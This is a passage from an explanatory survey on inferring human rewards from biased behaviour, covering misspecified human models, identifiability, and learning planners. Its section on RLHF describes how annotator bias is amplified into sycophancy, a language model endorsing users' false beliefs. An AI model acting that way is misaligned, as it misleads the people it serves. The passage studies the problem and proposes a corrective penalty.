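Chan and colleagues also tested learners that knew the person's bias exactly. With 30 observed steps, every type of bias except the prospect bias had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality, although the researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was best, followed by the illusion-of-control formula with n = 0.1 and noisy rationality with β = 10. Many other settings made inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

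This happens because a rational person often behaves the same way under different reward functions. In the gridworld, a rational person detours around the hole to a reward worth 4, whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so their behaviour reveals which value it has.

The expected information gain from earlier sections is also called mutual information. For behaviour π and reward function R, it is

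I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π).

H(R) is the entropy of the prior, and H(R | π) is the average entropy that remains after the learner has seen the behaviour. When the human model is correct, the remaining entropy equals the average log loss, so mutual information is the largest reduction in log loss that any learner can achieve.

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between an option worth θ and one worth nothing, where θ is 1, 2 or 3. A rational person always takes the first option, so a learner can't infer θ from their choices. A noisy-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on θ, so a learner that sees enough choices can work out θ. Chan and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of candidate values.

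The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars while staying close to a target speed. The learner is given how many steps ahead the driver plans and has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 50% |
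| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 25% |

The prior has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386, so the driver who plans seven steps ahead reveals almost nothing about the weight on speed. This driver merges between the two cars whatever the weight is. The more short-sighted drivers go off the road to overtake if the weight is high enough, and otherwise merge. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking, the learner can narrow the four candidates to two, for a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If only one does, the average log loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824. These values closely match the first two rows.

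To learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, the learner needs a precise model of the bias. The extra information may also be unnecessary if the system can imitate the person. In the example with θ, the first option is always best, so a system could imitate the rational person without knowing θ. Chan and colleagues point out that imitation is not enough in a new environment. If the first option carried a penalty there, the system would need to know θ to decide whether to take it.

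### How far a small error can spread

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the inferred reward improves as the human model becomes more accurate. They measured the human model's error as the KL divergence between the person's real and assumed choice probabilities, and the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

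One negative result is that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they like low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The person is noisy-rational, as the model assumes, except that when θ is near 0, they pick numbers within a trillionth of 1 a billion times as often as the model predicts. They still pick such a number less than 0.1% of the time, so the KL divergence between their actual choices and the model's predictions is only about 0.01. But if they do pick one, a learner using the noisy-rational model infers that θ is near 1, while a learner with the correct model would infer that it is near 0.

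The same construction works for any finite set of actions from a continuous range. Hong and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely in practice, because it would have to affect exactly the actions in the data and almost no others.

Their positive result is a bound on the expected reward error,

E[(θ̃ − θ*)²] ≤ (2/c) × KL,

where θ* is the true parameter, θ̃ is the inferred one, and KL is the model's average error under the true reward in the states the person visits. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each choice probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Hong and colleagues assume this for both the person's behaviour and the human model. With unlimited data, a short argument needs it only for the human model:

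1. At any θ, the learner's average loss is a constant plus the KL divergence between the real choices and the model's predictions.
2. The loss is lowest at θ̃. Because of the curvature, it is higher at θ* by at least (c/2)(θ̃ − θ*)².
3. This difference cannot exceed the divergence at θ*, because the divergence at θ̃ is never negative. Rearranging gives the bound.

For the annotators who favour length, let θ be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The true value of θ is −1. If θ must lie between −2 and 2, then c is 0.105. The model's error is 0.291, so the squared reward error can be at most 5.5. The learner infers that θ is 0.55, so the actual squared error is (0.55 + 1)², or 2.4. This is within the bound, but the learner still prefers A, the worse response. The bound guarantees the right preference only if annotators take the shortcut less than about 20% of the time, although the preference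 does not reverse until they take it 32% of the time.

The bound is of little use when c is very small. If gaps of up to 10 are possible, 2/c is about 44,000. There is no guarantee without log-concavity. Hong and colleagues give an example in which moving up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up could have a low θ or a high one, and a small modelling error might make the learner choose the wrong range. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

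### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors each standard human model tolerates when a learner has unlimited demonstrations. A model tolerates an error if the inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, by a stricter criterion, ranks all policies in the same order.

- *Perfect rationality* tolerates no errors under either criterion.
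- *Noisy rationality* leads to the right optimal policies if and only if the actions that the person takes most often in each state are exactly the best ones. This assumes that the person takes every action at least occasionally. It leads to the right ranking of policies only if the person really is noisy-rational, though β can be wrong.
- *Maximum causal entropy* leads to the right ranking only if the person follows that model, though the learner can be wrong about how much weight the person gives to randomness.

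The condition for finding the optimal policies under noisy rationality allows any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person still chooses the best action most often. It also explains the 32% threshold in the length example, because A becomes the more common choice at that point. However, the theorem assumes that some reward function reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. There may be no such function when a reward model has to fit many comparisons at once, and the model can then rank the less often chosen option in a pair higher, as an earlier section showed.

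None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about how actions change the environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) give a fuller treatment in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they prove that even a tiny error of either kind can have a large effect on the inferred reward.

Suppose a person can give up 90 units of reward today for a benefit worth 100.56 tomorrow. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the offer is worth 0.9 × 100.56 − 90 = 0.5, and a noisy-rational person with β = 1 accepts it 62% of the time. A learner that is given the loss of 90 but assumes γ = 0.91 infers from this acceptance rate that the benefit is 99.45. A system that plans with this inferred benefit and the correct discount factor values the offer at −0.5 and declines it.

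The inferred benefit is only about 1% too low, so the two reward functions are numerically close, but one favors accepting the offer and the other favors rejecting it. Hong and colleagues compare reward parameters, whereas Skalse and Abate use a distance, with a maximum of 1, that depends on how two reward functions rank policies. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5 by this measure. The difference in measurement explains much of the conflict between the optimistic and pessimistic theorems. The ranking of policies is more relevant for a system that will act on the inferred reward.

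Hong and colleagues' bound for a wrong discount factor is also very loose. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it allows a KL divergence of up to 133.

Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case, which may be rare. They also prove that if a human model is continuous, a tiny change in behaviour can greatly change the inferred reward, but the proof relies on people who hardly care about the outcome. With β = 1, someone who prefers A by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 picks A 49.75% of the time, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such weak reward functions. Limiting the candidate reward functions can also remove the sensitivity to the discount factor, for example if only one transition between states carries any reward.

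### From simulated biases to people

Chan and colleagues simulated biases because researchers cannot choose which biases a person has. Real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered, and nobody can observe their true reward functions.

Hong and colleagues did include a test with ten people, who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their steering. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then gave the learner a series of human models that mixed this imitation with near-optimal play in different proportions. The closer the model was to the imitated play, the smaller the error in the inferred position, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

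This test is narrow because the reward had only one unknown number and the network merged the habits of ten people into one player. The human models also improved in an unusually convenient way, since they became more like the policy that had generated the data. A new psychological theory might instead correct only one of two biases that had been cancelling each other out.

One simulated case is enough to show that a wrong model can be worse than the prior, or that a bias can be informative, but simulations are much weaker evidence of how often either happens with people. Chan and colleagues tried many strengths of each bias and reported the best. One of the top three settings, n = 0.1, is the opposite of an illusion of control, since it makes an 80% chance count as 53%. Their suggestion that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots learn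 more, still needs testing with real users.

### Errors that the data can reveal

Comparisons between three responses can show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) add up the log-odds of three preferences: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sum is always zero. In the earlier example, where people prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time, and A to C 80% of the time, the sum is 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.39 = 0.81.

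Wills and colleagues call the average square of this sum the triangle-curl. They prove that if the triangle-curl is above zero and all the probabilities stay away from 0 and 100%, the training loss has a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. If every set of three responses had a sum of 0.81, the floor would be at most 0.81²/24, or 0.027, above the loss of an unrestricted model.

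The learned reward can be wrong even when the triangle-curl is zero. If every annotator judges each response as if its length added a fixed bonus to its reward, the triangle-curl is still zero, and the model learns the bonus as part of the reward.

### How optimisation amplifies a shared bias

Annotators may also share a bias towards answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how such a bias passes from annotators to a finished language model. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief.

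The bias first enters the reward model. Suppose annotators choose between a response that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it, and they pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives agreement a reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With many pairs, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds, so the type of response chosen more often overall can get the lower average reward. If annotators choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth pair, agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09 and correction gets the higher average reward.

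Training then amplifies the gap. If π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving response y, the ideal result of optimisation with a penalty for drifting from that model is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(t r(y)),

where a larger t means stronger optimisation. Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and all agreeing responses have a reward 0.41 higher than all correcting ones. Agreement then rises to 27% at t = 1, 65% at t = 5 and 94% at t = 10. A mild bias in the annotators has become a nearly constant habit in the model.

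In general, the change in the rate of agreement is

Cov(A, exp(t r)) / E[exp(t r)],

where A is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and the covariance and average are over the original model's responses. If the original model never agrees with the false belief, there is nothing to amplify. When optimisation is weak, the direction of the change depends on the average rewards of the two kinds of response. When it is strong, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correction has the higher average.

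Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief, such as a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then generated several new responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

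These results support the account of how optimisation amplifies a biased reward, but the experiments did not test whether annotators' bias had caused the bias in the reward. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Annotators may prefer these responses because agreement seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important reason, the problem should be worse when the same person writes the question and judges the answers, but Shapira and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

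They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at the original 20%. They prove that the penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from rising, but they did not train a model with it. Like the reweighting of biased labels described earlier, the penalty requires information that the comparisons do not contain, in this case which responses agree with a belief and which beliefs are false.

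## Whether bias and preference can be told apart

An annotator who always picks the longer response may value detail or may not be reading the responses. If a learner has to infer both what people want and what mistakes they make, even unlimited data may not show which explanation is right. Part of this problem arises even with perfectly rational people, and observing them in more environments solves it. The harder part comes from not knowing how people turn what they want into actions.

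### Ambiguity with rational people

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, that lies on the way. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. In one maze, the agent walks 4 steps to y instead of 11 steps to x. With a discount factor of 0.8, the 7 extra steps reduce x to 0.8⁷, or 21%, of its value, so y must be worth at least 21% as much as x.

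If the learner can build any environment it likes, it can find the whole reward function:

1. Give the agent a choice between two states, and repeat this with the winners until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
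3. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 70% of the way from the worst to the best.

One environment can test many states at once, so measuring 100 states to within 1% of the range takes only about 20 environments. The method cannot determine the reward's scale or overall level, but these do not affect what a rational agent does. It must also assume that the reward is not zero everywhere, because a zero reward makes any behaviour optimal.

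A noisy-rational person's mistakes reveal more, but observing them in one environment is still not enough to determine the reward. Suppose someone gets 9 for entering a corridor and loses 10 on leaving it a minute later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the person behaves as if the corridor had no reward or penalty. With a discount factor of 0.8, the total is 9 − 8 = 1, and the person enters more often. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that behavior in two suitably different environments, or under two suitably different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that people follow the maximum causal entropy model described earlier and that the learner knows how noisy they are.

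A system that only has to act well in new environments needs less than this, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a milder condition for it. Skalse and Abate similarly compare the ambiguity that remains after unlimited data with the ambiguity an application can tolerate.

All these results assume that the learner knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Most also assume exponential discounting, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out. Those results do not cover people like Alice, who planned to eat at the café but gave in and had a donut.

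### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the learner knows how people choose. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's biases and turns a reward function into a policy. The learner knows the person's complete policy π, including what they would do in situations that never arise, and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

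For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π.

Every pair that produces π gives the observed behaviour the same likelihood, so the behaviour cannot change the odds between them. Suppose a learner thinks a daily smoker either wants to smoke and acts on it, or wants to quit and always gives in to temptation. If both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour and the learner starts with odds of 3 to 1, the odds are still 3 to 1 after the learner has seen the smoker smoke a thousand cigarettes. Observing the smoker in more environments does not help either, because π already covers them all.

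A system that knows nothing about the reward function also cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. The argument is short:

1. Let M be the largest possible regret. There is then a reward function R and a bad policy that falls short of the best policy for R by M.
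2. Suppose the system's own policy falls short of the best one by x. It then beats the bad policy by M − x.
3. If the true reward function is −R, the order is reversed and the system does worse than the bad policy by M − x.
4. The system's regret is therefore x under R and at least M − x under −R. One of these is at least M/2.

### Why simplicity does not exclude absurd explanations

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule does not exclude a planner that ignores what the person wants, even though such a planner seems contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something, and give three absurd pairs that are almost as simple as any pair can be.

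| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and smokes anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do at every moment |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Hates everything they do and always picks the worst option |

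These pairs are simple, each at most a few lines of code longer than the shortest pair that fits the behaviour. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function produces π, and a few more lines turn π into any pair in the table.

A more worrying pair comes from reversing both parts of a sensible explanation (p, R), so that the person wants the opposite of R and plans as if they wanted the opposite of that. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, but a system that inferred it would aim for whatever the person wants least.

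Favouring programs that run quickly does not solve the problem, because the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each pair in the table has one part that is trivially simple. Requiring both parts to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

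### How much the argument proves

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of human behaviour is a single character and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the absurd pairs add at most c bits. The condition is mild, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop in most languages.

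The constant c still matters because a common simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If the sensible pair were the shortest one, this prior could easily favour it over the pairs in the table. The reversed pair would be harder to dismiss. If reversing both parts takes 5 bits, the reversed pair stays about 3% as probable as the sensible pair, however much behaviour the learner observes.

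The result therefore depends on whether the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and give three arguments for it, which differ in strength:

- *Human irrationality is complicated.* In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already includes these differences. What has to be shown is that the sensible pair is more complicated than the policy, and this argument does not show it.
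- *People disagree about what is rational.* Judgements vary between cultures and between individuals, and some people change their minds after hearing an argument. If many decompositions are equally reasonable, picking one requires information that is not in the behaviour. This is the strongest of the arguments.
- *Nobody has found a simple rule for separating biases from wants.* This is weak evidence, because nobody can search through all the short programs that would reproduce a person's behaviour.

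Information about how a person reaches a decision could help tell bias and preference apart. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls her opponent's confident bet. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If she were a computer program, its code would show whether it used the cards or the opponent's behaviour. For a person, someone would first have to work out which brain activity represents the cards.

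Even complete knowledge of an agent's algorithm may not be enough to tell its biases from its preferences. In *Humans have no values*, a simple agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. That is its whole program, but several reward functions still seem plausible. For example, the agent may value pressing the first button, in which case the switch interferes with what it values, or it may value obeying the switch.

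### Assumptions about what counts as an error

To choose between pairs that produce the same behaviour, a learner needs an assumption about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. It works like a change to the prior, and no observation of behaviour can confirm it. The joint inference of bias and preference described earlier made such assumptions by allowing only a few kinds of planner.

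People constantly judge whether one another's choices reflect preference or bias, and they often agree. If a person pays more for wine after seeing a high but irrelevant number, hardly anyone would say that the person values wine more at that moment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, which a system could perhaps adopt. These assumptions could still be wrong, since people may all make the same mistake.

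One candidate assumption is that expressions of regret are sincere. Suppose that, when asked, 60% of people who want to quit smoking say they want to quit, and 10% of people who want to smoke say the same. If the smoker in the example says it, the probability that they want to quit rises from 25% to 67%. But the learner cannot estimate the 60% and 10% from behaviour alone, because that would require already knowing who wants to quit.

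*Normative assumptions regret* considers someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. If these statements are reliable, the person prefers the sword. However, they could still have wanted to lie about it and failed. If they also regularly try to get the sword, simplicity becomes useful again, because a planner that is rational about both actions and statements is simpler than one that is rational only about actions.

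The assumption is often false, for example when someone thanks a relative for a present they dislike. A learner could ask people when their statements are sincere, or use what they say about themselves more generally, as *Normative assumptions* suggests. But people also lie or leave things out when they answer those questions.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the planner under weaker assumptions than a list of known biases. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption is not enough on its own, because someone who maximises a reward and someone who minimises its negative behave identically in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward function in some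 tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

The network takes a gridworld and a reward function as input and outputs a policy. Its structure imitates repeated use of the Bellman equation. The two versions of the method work as follows:

- *Known rewards.* The network learns to reproduce the person's behaviour in 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The learner then fixes the network and adjusts the reward function in each of 1,000 new tasks until the network's output matches what the person did.
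- *Near-optimal start.* The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent. The learner then adjusts the network and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

The simulated people were of six types: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident about the most likely outcome of an action, underconfident about it, naive hyperbolic discounters and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each type was simulated with and without noisy-rational choices. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system obtained by planning with the inferred reward function, averaged over the types. The first two rows use the same kind of network, trained to imitate an optimal or a noisy-rational agent. The last row replaces the network with an almost exact calculation of optimal behaviour.

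| Human model | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumed noisy-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learned from near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But without noise, the learned planners did no better than a network that assumed optimal behaviour, even though five of the six types were biased. Most of the overall advantage came from not having to know in advance whether the person was noisy. Learning the bias itself helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the version with known rewards reached over 98% and neither assumed model exceeded 77%.

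The last row shows the drawback of using a network. Without noise, the exact planner beat both learned planners for every type of person, although its assumption was wrong for most of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Better networks could change this. The researchers suggest combining learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

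Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost useless, at 2.6% of the maximum. Yet the version without it predicted behaviour better than the others. In new gridworlds with the walls moved, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. The theorem would lead one to expect this, since many wrong pairs of planner and reward function predict behaviour well.

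The experiments used only simulated people. The assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks is also strong, because people may rely on different habits when they drive, shop or compare texts.

### Changing what the user experiences

A learner that can intervene may be able to separate explanations that it could not separate by observing alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. The user learns by Bayes' rule and chooses by Thompson sampling, but may misperceive the outcomes. An AI system observes only the user's choices.

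The paper's impossibility result is about a bias that does not depend on what the user believes. The user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose a biased user has u = 1 and v = 0.5, and two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time. To this user, they seem to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 60% and 80% of the time would have the same experiences and, with the same prior, make each choice with the same probability. A system that has data only on the choices therefore can't tell these users apart better than by guessing, though one that also had data on the real outcomes could. The bias in this example is fairly harmless, because the better option still seems better.

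Confirmation bias is more damaging. The more a user with this bias expects success, the more likely they are to perceive a failure as a success. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a user may stay with a worse option forever. In a simulation with four options, the biased user lost 17 times as much reward as an unbiased one over 1,000 choices. The impossibility proof does not cover confirmation bias, so whether passive observation can detect it is still an open question.

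The system can detect bias by making the user's favourite option fail several times in a row and checking whether the user keeps choosing it. In one simulation, the user initially expected the option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 failures, an unbiased user expects success 23% of the time and will probably switch. A user who perceived all 16 failures as successes expects success 95% of the time and keeps choosing the same option.

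In this simulation, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two kinds of user almost completely. A gentler version, which let users choose freely and intervened only when they picked the option being tested, took 27 rounds but caused an unbiased user only about 10 failures. However, the simulated bias was so extreme that the biased user would at first have recognised only about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for weaker biases, but it became slower as the difference between the users shrank, and eventually stopped working.

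The same intervention may not work for a bias that does not depend on beliefs. If v = 0, the user recognises every failure, so a forced failure affects them exactly as it affects the unbiased user they resemble.

These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's, because their policy π already includes how the person reacts to every intervention. The test works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of user and assume that both learn and choose in a known way. A real user might stay with a failing option out of habit, or because they rightly suspect that the failures are fake. Biechy and colleagues did not test people. They say that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive in practice and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

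### Choosing tasks that reveal how people plan

A less intrusive approach is to give people tasks in which different ways of planning lead to different behaviour. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) chooses such tasks by expected information gain, the criterion described in earlier sections for choosing comparisons and demonstrations.

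One study used a planning game in which the player sees a branching tree with a hidden reward at each point. Each click reveals one reward and takes 1 off the player's score. The player then chooses a path and collects the rewards along it. The learner has to infer how many steps ahead the player looks (one, two or three) and how many revealed rewards the player can remember (two or five).

In the smallest tree, with two levels, all the simulated players behaved almost identically, so the learner could only guess among the six combinations. With five levels, the learner identified the right combination 88% of the time. The five-level tree usually gave the most information, but smaller trees gave more per click.

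Calculating the expected information gain exactly is slow, so Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. The network ranked the trees correctly, but so did the simple rule of choosing the largest tree. The method would be more useful where the best task is less obvious.

The players were again simulated. The learner knew the rewards and the form of the planner, so the method measures how people plan, not what they want. A learner could use these measurements as its human model when it infers preferences in other tasks, but only if people look as far ahead and remember as much in those tasks as they do in the game.
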